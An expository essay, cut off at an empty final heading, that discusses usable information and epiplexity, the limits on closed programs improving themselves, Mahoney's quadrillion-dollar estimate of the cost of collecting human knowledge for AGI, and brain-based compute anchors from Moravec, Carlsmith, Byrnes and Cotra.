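Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer. They begin with a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and its error is log₂ of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average error that any method in V achieves for Y, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest when the method can also see X. The usable information, which they call V-information, is

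I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is the same as mutual information.

Suppose an army sends a long encrypted order to attack at either dawn or dusk, both equally likely. With unlimited computing, an enemy could break the code, so the encrypted message carries 1 bit of mutual information about the time of the attack. An analyst who can only read ordinary text still has to guess, so the usable information is close to zero. Decryption raises it to 1 bit. The data-processing inequality still holds for mutual information but fails for usable information, because processing the message has made the analyst better informed. Xu and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to images. The pixels already contain all the picture's information about its subject, but a simple classifier may only be able to use features that a neural network has extracted from them.

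The definition limits how long a prediction may take but not how long it takes to find the method. If V contains a method with the decryption key built in, the encrypted order counts as fully usable, even if finding the key would take billions of years. Finzi and colleagues raise this objection in general terms and apply a single time limit to both training and prediction when they estimate their own measure.

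### Epiplexity

Their measure, epiplexity, separates learnable structure from what looks like noise. Imagine sending a dataset X to someone in two parts, first a model and then whatever the model leaves unpredicted. A model P is a program that assigns probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit T. The best model, P*, is the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The epiplexity of X is the length of P*. The second term for the same model is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of X still looks random to an observer with time T. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because "all lists are equally likely" is a very short model. An alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either.

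A secure pseudorandom generator might turn a 256-bit secret into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is still 256 bits, but Finzi et al. prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption. A deterministic program can therefore create a lot of information for a time-limited observer, although in this case the observer cannot use it.

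The theorems about structure are much weaker. Finzi and his co-authors prove, under a similar assumption, that the epiplexity of some families of data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, a result they admit is very modest. They also think the best model can probably be arbitrarily longer than the program that generated the data, but they have no proof. The case for large gains in structure depends on their experiments.

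They estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and adding up how much the prediction error on each piece of data exceeds the final error. If the error falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. They say this shortcut is not rigorous. It usually gives figures several times higher than a stricter method, in which one model learns from another, but both methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

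### What the experiments found

The clearest experiment used cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | What the models learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
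|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | They soon predicted the last row as well as possible | Low | Low |
| 30 | They made no progress | Very high | Almost none |
| 54 | They kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

The three programs are almost identical and used the same amount of computation to generate their data, yet only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn. A closed program that simply keeps running may therefore gain nothing useful.

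A second experiment with rule 54 showed that much of this knowledge consisted of shortcuts for models without enough time to run the simulation. One type of model predicted the last row directly, while another could write out the steps in between. With little computing, the direct models did better, probably by learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and their epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule and were just applying it.

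*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that epiplexity can collapse if the learner receives the code of the simulator that generated the data. Having the code helps only if there is time to run it, so this does not rule out that a closed program, which already has its own code, can gain knowledge by computing. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a player with one minute can't work it out from the rules alone and still needs shortcuts.

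Models can also learn methods that the program generating their data never used. In one test, a program made a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, then used it to write sequences of 512 symbols. The researchers showed the model only part of the table. The model learned to use that part and to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the program never needed to do because it had the whole table.

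Even the order of the data affected epiplexity. Finzi and his co-authors trained some models on chess games with the moves before the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. Inferring the moves from the final position is harder than following the moves to it, and the models that had to do so had higher epiplexity. After further training, they were about as good as the others at chess puzzles but significantly better at judging which side was ahead. The researchers caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any given task, since what a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

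None of these models improved itself. People chose the rules, the datasets and the order, and a closed program would have to make such choices alone. Epiplexity does not yet help much with those choices. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither way of estimating it gives a continuous signal that takes little compute, which would be needed to train a model towards it directly.

### Byrnes's three reserves

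Byrnes lists three reserves that a program could use to improve:

- **Inferences it has not made.** A program that knows the axioms of mathematics has not thereby proved every theorem.
- **Data it has not read.** When Byrnes wrote, he believed that no AI had watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube.
- **Plans it has not carried out.** An early AGI would probably not be doing every remote job in the world while also starting countless new projects.

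He would also count a program as improving itself if it made its own code run faster, or if it obtained more computers and ran a million cooperating copies of itself.

Only the unmade inferences and faster code are fully available to a closed program as Mahoney defined it. Videos are outside information unless someone stores them in the machine before sealing it, and most plans require contact with the world. Mahoney's distinction is less useful for estimating cost, because copying an existing video costs far less than paying someone to explain their job, even though both provide outside information.

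### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wondered why machines seemed able to build only simpler machines, while living things had evolved into more complex ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his answer that there is a critical size below which a machine's offspring are simpler than their parent, but above which they can be equally complex or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He described "complication" as "the potentiality to do things", so he meant ability rather than the length of a description.

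His design had a controller, a copier, a constructor and a tape that described all three. The controller makes the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. The tape does not need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If someone adds another device to the machine and its description to the tape, the offspring inherit both. If a random disturbance then alters that part of the tape, the offspring inherit the change, so evolution can begin.

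Von Neumann's self-copying machine disproves the idea that a machine's offspring must be simpler than the machine itself. But its new abilities come from random disturbances and from an environment in which some offspring survive and others don't. Mahoney excluded both, so the machine does not conflict with the limit on a closed program.

Zhang and his co-authors propose a similar threshold for AI. They start from Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can behave as if it had received its own source code as input. Such a program can simulate itself for a limited number of steps, score the result and use the score to change its code. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this ability, and they call the required level the "introspection threshold". In their view, current language models have only partial access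 to their own workings and probably lie below it.

The construction partly answers Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle", since a program can contain and run a complete description of itself, even if that is less than understanding it. The threshold remains a conjecture, which Zhang and his co-authors limit to their formal model. It cannot hold for every kind of self-improvement, because the program in Mahoney's model that prints ever larger multiples of t improves indefinitely without simulating or testing itself. The researchers also stress that a program above the threshold might not get better, because its progress depends on how it scores and changes its own code. They assume a suitable scoring function, so Mahoney's question about judging a more intelligent successor remains unanswered.

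### Facts that a program still has to observe

If someone flips a coin and hides the result, no amount of thought will reveal it. Byrnes agrees with Anton that building a more intelligent successor would not help either, but he thinks people who expect recursive self-improvement never claimed otherwise. Yudkowsky similarly concedes in *Complexity and Intelligence* that looking at the real stars helps an observer establish where in the universe they are, even if it may teach them little mathematics.

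With enough computing power, a closed program could simulate every possible version of a city, and one of them would match the real city exactly, but the program could not tell which one. Identifying one of 2^k equally likely versions takes k bits, and those bits have to come from the city. If a region has 1,000 hospital wards and each independently uses one of eight equally likely night-shift patterns, the program lacks 3,000 bits about which patterns the wards use, however long it runs.

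Better reasoning can reduce the amount of observation needed. If the program already has the wards' staffing levels and the laws on working hours, and these rule out all but two patterns for each ward, only 1,000 bits are missing. Existing records might even contain the answer in a form nobody has worked out how to read, like the encrypted order. The theorems do not settle how much of what a general intelligence needs could be recovered this way, which is an empirical question. For the bits that reasoning cannot recover, someone still has to visit the wards or ask the people who work there.

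## The argument that general intelligence would cost about a quadrillion dollars

In 2013, Mahoney estimated that general intelligence would cost $1 quadrillion, mostly to collect one gigabit (10^9 bits) of knowledge from each person, as fast as people can speak or type. He has since stressed that this sum would pay for several billion human-level intelligences, enough to replace the whole workforce, and that a single one would cost far less.

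Software accounts for almost none of the quadrillion dollars. Mahoney envisioned a network of many specialised programs that would exchange messages with people and pass each question to whichever program had the most relevant knowledge. In July 2011 he compared writing the network's code to designing the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the basic standards of the web, which took one person six weeks. He compared filling the network with knowledge to building the web itself. He later estimated that human DNA holds as much information as 300 million lines of code, and that programmers write about 10 lines a day. At $1,000 a day, that much code would cost $30 billion, or 0.003% of a quadrillion dollars.

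Mahoney supports the estimate with his argument about closed programs and with computer simulations from his 1998 master's thesis, in which an index spread over many machines kept working as it grew. He admits that neither rules out a cheaper route.

### Rebuilding the sum

Mahoney's recollection gives the total, the gigabit per person and the way of collecting it. The calculation below is a reconstruction, which assumes 8 billion people, 10 bits a second and a wage of $5 an hour:

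8 × 10^9 people × 10^9 bits = 8 × 10^18 bits

8 × 10^18 bits ÷ 10 bits per second = 8 × 10^17 seconds, or about 2.2 × 10^14 hours

2.2 × 10^14 hours × $5 per hour = about $1.1 quadrillion

The speed is plausible. Mahoney assumes that people speak about 150 words a minute, or about 15 characters a second, and he thinks a good compressor can reduce English text to about 1 bit per character by removing what is predictable. At that rate, speech conveys about 15 bits a second, and typing at 40 words a minute conveys about 4.

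One person would need 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time dictation, to pass on their gigabit of knowledge, at a cost of about $139,000. Multiplying that cost by 8 billion people gives about a quadrillion dollars. A single AGI that could do most intellectual work would need to know more than any one person does, so on these assumptions it would cost somewhere between the two figures.

The total depends heavily on how much people's knowledge overlaps. If 99% of each person's knowledge is common to everyone, the network has to collect that part only once, for about $139,000. The remaining 1% is 10 million bits per person, or 280 hours of dictation, and the total falls to about $11 trillion.

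But "known to others" need not mean known to everyone. A recipe that two sisters share is part of the overlap, and collecting it once instead of twice only halves its cost. If m people on average know each item in the shared 99%, the total is

$1.1 quadrillion × (0.01 + 0.99/m)

which is about $560 trillion when m is 2 and $120 trillion when m is 10. It approaches $11 trillion only when m reaches the thousands.

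| Change to the reconstruction | Total |
|---|---|
| None | $1.1 quadrillion |
| Everyone speaks at 15 bits a second | $740 trillion |
| Everyone types at 4 bits a second | $2.8 quadrillion |
| People charge $100 an hour | $22 quadrillion |
| Ten people know each item in the shared 99% | $120 trillion |
| Everyone knows the whole of the shared 99% | $11 trillion |

The lowest total also assumes that nobody wastes time repeating what the network already has. In the 2011 discussion, Mahoney pointed out that a computer can compress many similar messages to save space, but people still have to spend time on the full uncompressed length. If all 8 billion people recited everything they knew, the cost would still be $1.1 quadrillion, regardless of how much their knowledge overlapped. The cost would fall to $11 trillion only if the network could predict what each person was likely to know and collect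 only the rest.

Even the full quadrillion dollars might be worth paying. In 2019 Mahoney put the world's annual spending on human work at $87 trillion, so a quadrillion dollars would cover between eleven and twelve years of it. His figure is close to total world output, so wages alone were lower.

### Where the gigabit comes from

Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009) uses the psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate that people hold about 10^9 bits in long-term memory. Landauer based this on how fast people learn and forget. Counting synapses would have given a far larger number. In 2008 Mahoney assumed that the brain uses 10^15 synapses to store its 10^9 bits, or a million synapses per bit.

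Mahoney mentions two other reasons for a figure of about 10^9 bits. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that within fifty years a machine with 10^9 bits of memory could pass for human in a typed conversation, although he did not explain how he got the number. Mahoney also estimates that someone who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening will process about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, which compresses to 10^9 bits at 1 bit per character. The gigabyte is probably a little low, since one hour a day at 150 words a minute adds up to about 1.4 gigabytes over seventy years. But it measures what people hear and read, much of which they forget. In an earlier note, *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, Mahoney allowed a wider range, from 10^8 to 10^10 bits of compressed training text. In the reconstruction, that range corresponds to total costs from $110 trillion to $11 quadrillion.

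In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information that cannot be compressed further. With that many bits, the reconstruction comes to about $110 quadrillion. His 100 billion bits is an upper limit, so it does not contradict Landauer's much lower figure.

Mahoney chose the gigabit for a machine that has to hold a conversation, and he argues that a machine can learn from words anything that a conversation can test. A blind person, for example, can correctly say that the sky is blue after hearing it from someone else. Mahoney accepts that people can't learn some things from words, such as how to swim or how to recognise a particular face, but no typed question tests these. Many jobs do require such knowledge, such as a nurse's ability to find a vein by touch, which she could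 not dictate. For physical work, the gigabit therefore leaves out knowledge that an employer would have to pay for.

### Prediction, time and memory

Knowledge is the largest item in the estimate, but the network would also need computers. Mahoney's second claim is that intelligence, by which he means accuracy at predicting text, grows only with the logarithm of computing time and memory. Each equal improvement would then require several times as much of both.

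His reason for accepting that substitute goes back to 1999. Answering the question "What are roses?", as Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued, seems to take the same knowledge of the world as completing "Roses are ___". Suppose a machine knows how likely people are to produce any given piece of text. For a question q and a possible answer a, it can calculate

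P(a|q) = P(q followed by a) / P(q)

and choose its answers with the same probabilities as a person would. A judge who can only exchange typed messages could not tell the two apart. Mahoney concedes that not everyone accepts this as a test of general intelligence, since it leaves out vision, music and control of a robot's body, all of which a machine would need in order to replace human labour.

Compression directly measures how well a program predicts text, because better predictions make a smaller file. If the program gives the next character a probability p, a compressor can store that character in log₂(1/p) bits. A character given a probability of 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit, while one given a probability of 1 in 32 takes 5 bits.

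Since 2006 Mahoney has ranked programs by how far they can shrink the first billion characters of a copy of English Wikipedia. He adds the size of the decompression program to the result, so that nobody can win by hiding the text inside it. These four entries come from the March 2026 edition of Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, with the sizes converted to bits per character:

| Program | Bits per character | Nanoseconds per character | Memory in megabytes |
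|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.58 | 101 | 1.6 |
| ppmd | 1.47 | 880 | 256 |
| paq8hp12any | 1.06 | 37,660 | 1,850 |
| cmix | 0.87 | 622,949 | 30,950 |

If the trend were exactly logarithmic, every tenfold increase in time would save the same number of bits. Instead, the saving per tenfold increase is about 1.2 bits from gzip to ppmd, 0.25 from ppmd to paq8hp12any and 0.16 from paq8hp12any to cmix, so returns diminish even faster than Mahoney's rule implies. Compression has to level off eventually, because no program can predict the random part of a text. The comparison is rough, since contributors timed their programs on different computers, and a better method can also save bits without taking longer. For example, lpaq9m takes about as long as ppmd but gets down to 1.15 bits, using six times the memory.

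The best programs now compress the Wikipedia file to less than 1 bit per character, the figure Mahoney considers typical of English. This doesn't mean they predict English better than people do, because the file is full of formatting codes, many of which are easy to guess.

The benchmark is also a poor guide to large language models. *hutter prize*, an essay on a related contest, explains that a rule that counts the program's size toward the score excludes these models almost automatically. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves a hundredth of a bit per character needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size, and the benchmark has one gigabyte. The trend therefore describes fairly small programs, most of which learn the text as they compress it.

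Mahoney's tests covered up to 32 gigabytes of memory and up to a million operations per character. For human-level prediction, he set a target of 10^13 bits of memory and 10^14 operations per character, assuming that a tenth of the brain processes language. These targets are about forty times the maximum memory he tested and a hundred million times the maximum number of operations per character.

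A language model can come close to the memory target while remaining far below the computing target. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the invented model with 100 billion parameters occupies 1.6 × 10^12 bits, about a sixth of the memory target. If each token averages four characters, running the model takes about 5 × 10^10 operations per character, one two-thousandth of the computing target. A model would need about 625 billion parameters to reach the memory target of 10^13 bits, but about 200 trillion to reach the computing target of 10^14 operations per character. Mahoney wrote in December 2025 that AI had existed for three years. If he was right, his computing target was probably much too high.

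### Cheaper ways to collect what people know

People have already written down a great deal, and copying it costs far less than dictating it. Software learned to recognise faces from huge collections of photographs, without anyone describing a face to it. A program that can read the web acquires knowledge in the same way, much faster than anyone can speak.

Mahoney's figures suggest that training text contains only a small part of the knowledge needed. Ten trillion tokens are about 4 × 10^13 characters. At 1 bit per character, and with no repetition, they contain as much information as 40,000 people know. Reconstructing everyone's knowledge would require 200,000 times as much, or 2,000 times as much if 99% of each person's knowledge is shared by everyone. Most of the knowledge unique to each person is never published.

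A machine may not need everything a person knows. A person's gigabit of knowledge includes the faces of old classmates, the plots of films and the way to a childhood friend's house, and the reconstruction prices all of this at the same rate as professional skill. It also counts the knowledge of infants and pensioners. If everyone shares 99% of what they know, and only 1% of the remainder matters to anyone's work, the cost falls from $11 trillion to about $110 billion. The second percentage is a guess, since nobody has measured it well, and it could change the total by more than any other number in the calculation.

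Recordings avoid the limit on how fast people speak. A camera or a program that logs keystrokes can collect information while people do their ordinary work, which their employers already pay for. This could remove most of the wages from Mahoney's estimate, leaving the cost of equipment, storage and processing. But a recording takes up far more bits than the knowledge in it. Mahoney notes that good-quality speech takes about 8,000 bits a second to store as sound and about 20 as compressed text, so more than 99% of the recording is the sound of the voice and background noise rather than the words. A recording also misses anything that didn't happen while it was running. A month of video from a hospital ward would show how the nurses divided up the night shifts, but it might not show what they do when several of them are absent at once.

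Unlike human workers, programs can pass anything one copy learns to all the others. A million accountants each have to be taught accounting, but a program can be taught it once and copied a million times. This is a strong objection to the $1.1 quadrillion figure, which is based on paying 8 billion people to explain many of the same things. It is much weaker against the $11 trillion figure, which is already based on the network learning what people have in common only once. The remaining knowledge differs between people and workplaces, so a copy that has learned how one hospital ward runs still has to learn about the others.

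*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* makes a similar point about knowledge in general. Chess has simple, fixed rules and players can see the whole board, so better algorithms and more computing power always improve a chess program. Translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge, and one kind of knowledge can't replace another. Some knowledge also goes out of date. The reconstruction estimates the cost of collecting knowledge only once, but a hospital ward may change its shifts next month, and a program that works there has to learn the new ones.

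### Knowledge that people cannot or will not hand over

Some valuable knowledge is secret. A company may refuse to sell its customer list or manufacturing methods at any price near $5 an hour, and employees have little reason to explain their jobs to a system meant to replace them. Experts also cost more than the average worker. At $100 an hour, the $11 trillion becomes $220 trillion.

At $5 an hour, a developer who spends $1 billion on data could buy 200 million hours of dictation, enough to collect the full gigabit from 7,200 people or the last 1% from 720,000. At $100 an hour, the same money would cover 360 or 36,000 people, respectively. A few billion dollars could therefore pay experts in many professions to describe their work in detail, but it would be a tiny fraction of what Mahoney thought necessary for replacing everyone.

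Other knowledge is tacit: people can use it but can't explain it. Paying people more would not enable them to explain how they balance on a bicycle. A machine might instead learn such skills through practice, as people do. Developers would then pay for trials instead of a teacher's time, and trials may be cheap in a simulator but expensive on a factory floor.

Science and invention may also require knowledge that nobody has yet. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) argues that language models' progress would slow if they had to run experiments or act in the world to become more intelligent. It also notes that no slowdown had appeared by then, and that METR's measurements showed progress speeding up. But those measurements mainly concern software engineering, and it is unclear whether the trend extends to work that involves acting in the physical world or collecting data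 from it. Mahoney's estimate covers only knowledge that people already have, so any costly experiments would add to it.

### The job market as a test

In December 2025 Mahoney suggested that the high cost of automation might now be obvious, because three years of AI had "yet to put a dent in the job market". This is weak support for his estimate, because jobs could survive for other reasons. Firms take time to reorganise, customers may prefer to deal with people, and a system that gets one task in a hundred seriously wrong may be useless even if it knows everything a human worker does.

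Mahoney gives another explanation in the same essay. He writes that machines have always made goods cheaper, and that people spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. If this is still true, AI could take over a large share of today's tasks without reducing total employment. A fall in employment would not refute his cost estimate, because the estimate is for automating all labour, and the first jobs to go could be those whose knowledge was cheapest to collect.

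Comparing occupations would be a better test. If collecting knowledge is the main obstacle, AI should spread fastest in work that people have documented thoroughly, and much more slowly where each workplace has its own unwritten habits, even when the reasoning is no harder. Mahoney's argument would predict rapid progress in software engineering, because programmers publish enormous amounts of code and discussion of how it works. But that progress could instead come mainly from a computer's ability to run software and check the result, so the comparison would have to include occupations with good records but no quick way of checking the work.

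## Cost estimates based on the human brain

The human brain is the only known system with general intelligence, so researchers use it to estimate the cost of computing. They work out how many operations a brain performs per second, then what the same number would cost on a machine. Mahoney's computing target came from a similar calculation. His quadrillion-dollar estimate also includes the cost of knowledge, which most brain-based estimates leave out.

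### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robots already had vision programs that did similar work. By Moravec's count, the retina looks for edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each point, which gives

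1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second. This estimate assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Simulating each neuron separately would probably take more computation.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could execute a few trillion instructions per second. At that price, enough computing power to match one brain would have cost about $1 billion. Moravec saw no reason to spend that much to imitate one person when millions of people were available at low cost. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

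Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than people. If Christiano is right, Deep Blue used far more computing power than it needed, and we can learn little about the rest of the brain from the match.

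### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The method he trusts most is to count the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. A simple model of a signal's effect takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated. The total is therefore between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He expects learning to fit within this range and the brain's other forms of signalling, many of them slower, to add little to it.

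Carlsmith also tried Moravec's method. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it also anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling up from these networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He treats this as only weak evidence that his own range is too low, because the networks may use far more computing than the task needs.

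Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power supply of about 20 watts could perform at most 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. A machine might need more than this, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary FLOP, but several experts were confident that the true requirement is much lower.

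Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary below 10%. He compares making these estimates to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The builder learns how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

### Byrnes's gaming computer

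Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and revises it downwards. He thinks the brain's synapses pass on 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second and that 1 FLOP is plenty for each, so 10^14 FLOP/s should be more than enough. He would also divide this by another large factor, perhaps 100, because a machine could run the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating the cells that carry it out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the figure of 100.

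In January 2023, Byrnes put the probability at 75% that one high-end gaming PC, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AGI at human speed. By AGI he meant a system that could match the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science and technology. But he assumed that someone had already discovered how to build it and had spent a few years making it efficient. At the time, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was that AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times as much computing power. Byrnes suspected that the forecasters were imagining a much larger version of today's language models, which might pass Metaculus's easier test without any new ideas.

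The card's 24 gigabytes of memory would also be enough to hold Byrnes's upper limit on learned information, which is 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. Moravec had assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which would take more than 4,000 such cards to store. The gaming-computer claim therefore depends as much on a low estimate of human memory as on the estimate of the brain's processing speed.

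### What an hour of thinking would cost

The chip in the earlier training example sustains 10^15 FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour. Carlsmith's central figure matches one of these chips, so an hour of human-level thinking would cost $2. His range runs from 2 cents to $200. Byrnes's figure gives 20 cents, and the Metaculus forecast gives $600. A machine would undercut almost any wage at the low end of these estimates and cost more than most professionals at the high end.

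If three billion people each work 2,000 hours a year, machines that cost $2 an hour could do all their thinking for $12 trillion a year, well below Mahoney's $87 trillion estimate for human work. But this would take almost 700 million chips running day and night, and that demand would raise the price. The calculation also assumes that someone has already trained the program.

### From running a brain to training one

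In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used estimates of the brain's computing power to calculate how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The concept is close to AGI but is defined by a model's effects rather than its abilities. Her "anchors" are different estimates of how much computing it took to produce a human mind.

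The simplest answer treats growing up as the training run. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

At $2 an hour, the example chip performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so this training run would cost about $560,000. Buying chips gives a similar result. The V100 chip in Carlsmith's 2020 example cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Over three years of continuous use, it would perform about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding electricity costs.

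Ten thousand of the rented chips could do the 32 years of processing in 28 hours, if they could learn from different experiences at once and combine the results. Neural networks can do this, but nobody knows whether the brain's method of learning would allow it. The $560,000 covers only processing. A child also receives information from the world throughout those years, much of it from parents and teachers, and Mahoney tried to estimate the cost of that information.

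Cotra considered 10^24 FLOP much too low. She assumed that a machine would need about a thousand human lifetimes' worth of computing, or 10^27 FLOP. According to a 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, she rejected the lower figure partly because human technology is generally less efficient than its natural counterparts. Another reason was that the lower figure would imply a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used enough computing to be transformative. Her final median for the lifetime anchor was 10^28 FLOP.

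The evolution anchor counts the computing done by every nervous system in our ancestry. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes Cotra's calculation, which assumed 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. Together these animals performed about 10^25 FLOP per second for a billion years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 FLOP. This total leaves out the computing that a developer repeating evolution would need to simulate the animals' environment.

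Between these extremes are the neural-network anchors, to which Cotra gave the most weight. They assume a model about ten times as demanding to run as the brain, at 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. From the design of existing networks she inferred that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Training then takes

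FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle factor is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has improved or worsened the model. For short horizons, between 1 and 1,000 seconds, the median estimate is 10^32 FLOP. With a horizon of 30 seconds, this works out to about 3 × 10^14 data points, or one for every parameter.

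Another estimate, the genome anchor, is for a model that has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes and learns from experiences that each last years. The table shows Epoch AI's summary of the medians and weights, with prices at $2 an hour per chip.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | $5.6 billion |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% | $56 trillion |
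| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | $560 trillion |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | $17 quadrillion |
| Neural network, horizon of days to years | 10^37 | 20% | $5.6 quintillion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | $56 sextillion |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all these figures are far too low. The price under the evolution anchor is 10^17 times the price under the simple lifetime calculation, so doubling or halving the rental rate hardly matters by comparison. The evolution anchor would cost as much as the world spends on human work in more than 600 million years.

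These prices are for 2020 methods, and Cotra didn't expect anyone to pay them. She assumed that developers would eventually spend up to 1% of the largest country's GDP on one training run, or a few hundred billion dollars for the United States. She estimated when cheaper chips and better algorithms would bring each anchor within that budget. Epoch AI projected that, without better algorithms, the largest training runs would pass the lowest anchor around August 2030 and the evolution anchor in the 2070s.

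### Matching the computing without the algorithm

A computer as fast as the brain would still need software that can think. Moravec argued that AI programs had improved about as quickly as researchers got faster hardware. In his own field, robot vision, each tenfold increase in speed had made new tasks possible. Carlsmith is more cautious. He says that creating the software could be extremely, perhaps prohibitively, difficult even with a fast enough computer. But he points out that training partly addresses this problem, because it uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand.

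PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than twice the simple lifetime figure, and it was not an AGI. So with some training methods, a childhood's worth of computing is not enough to produce an AGI. It could still be enough with the brain's method, which is what Byrnes has in mind when he says that important new ideas are needed.

The two kinds of estimate differ widely. If a model uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 10^32 FLOP is enough for about 300 million years of experience, while a person needs about 30. Byrnes notes the same discrepancy, a factor of roughly ten million, between the amount of training that brains seem to need and the amount implied by current language models. He has no good explanation for it.

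Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defends the method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. However, the method gives a useful upper limit on cost only if developers know how to set up a training run that would succeed with enough computing, since repeating evolution with 10^41 FLOP, for example, might produce only worms.

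### What a newborn brain already contains

Evolution shaped a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so an estimate that counts only the computation of one lifetime may leave out most of the training. On this view, a machine that began with random parameters would need an amount of computation closer to the evolution anchor.

Moravec's figures are evidence against this. An insect's genome is large enough to specify all its neurons' connections, but the human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. Most of the human brain's detailed wiring must therefore come from growth and learning. Byrnes concludes that evolution supplied mainly a learning method, with some fine-tuned settings and a rough layout, and that a small team of programmers could find these by trial and error.

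But something with a short description can be very hard to find, like the factors of a 600-digit number. The size of the genome limits how much information evolution passed on, but doesn't measure how much searching it took to find that information. Byrnes's low estimate also depends on programmers being able to search much more efficiently than evolution did. They probably can, since evolution makes blind changes and waits a generation for each result, but nobody knows by how much.

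### The horizon length

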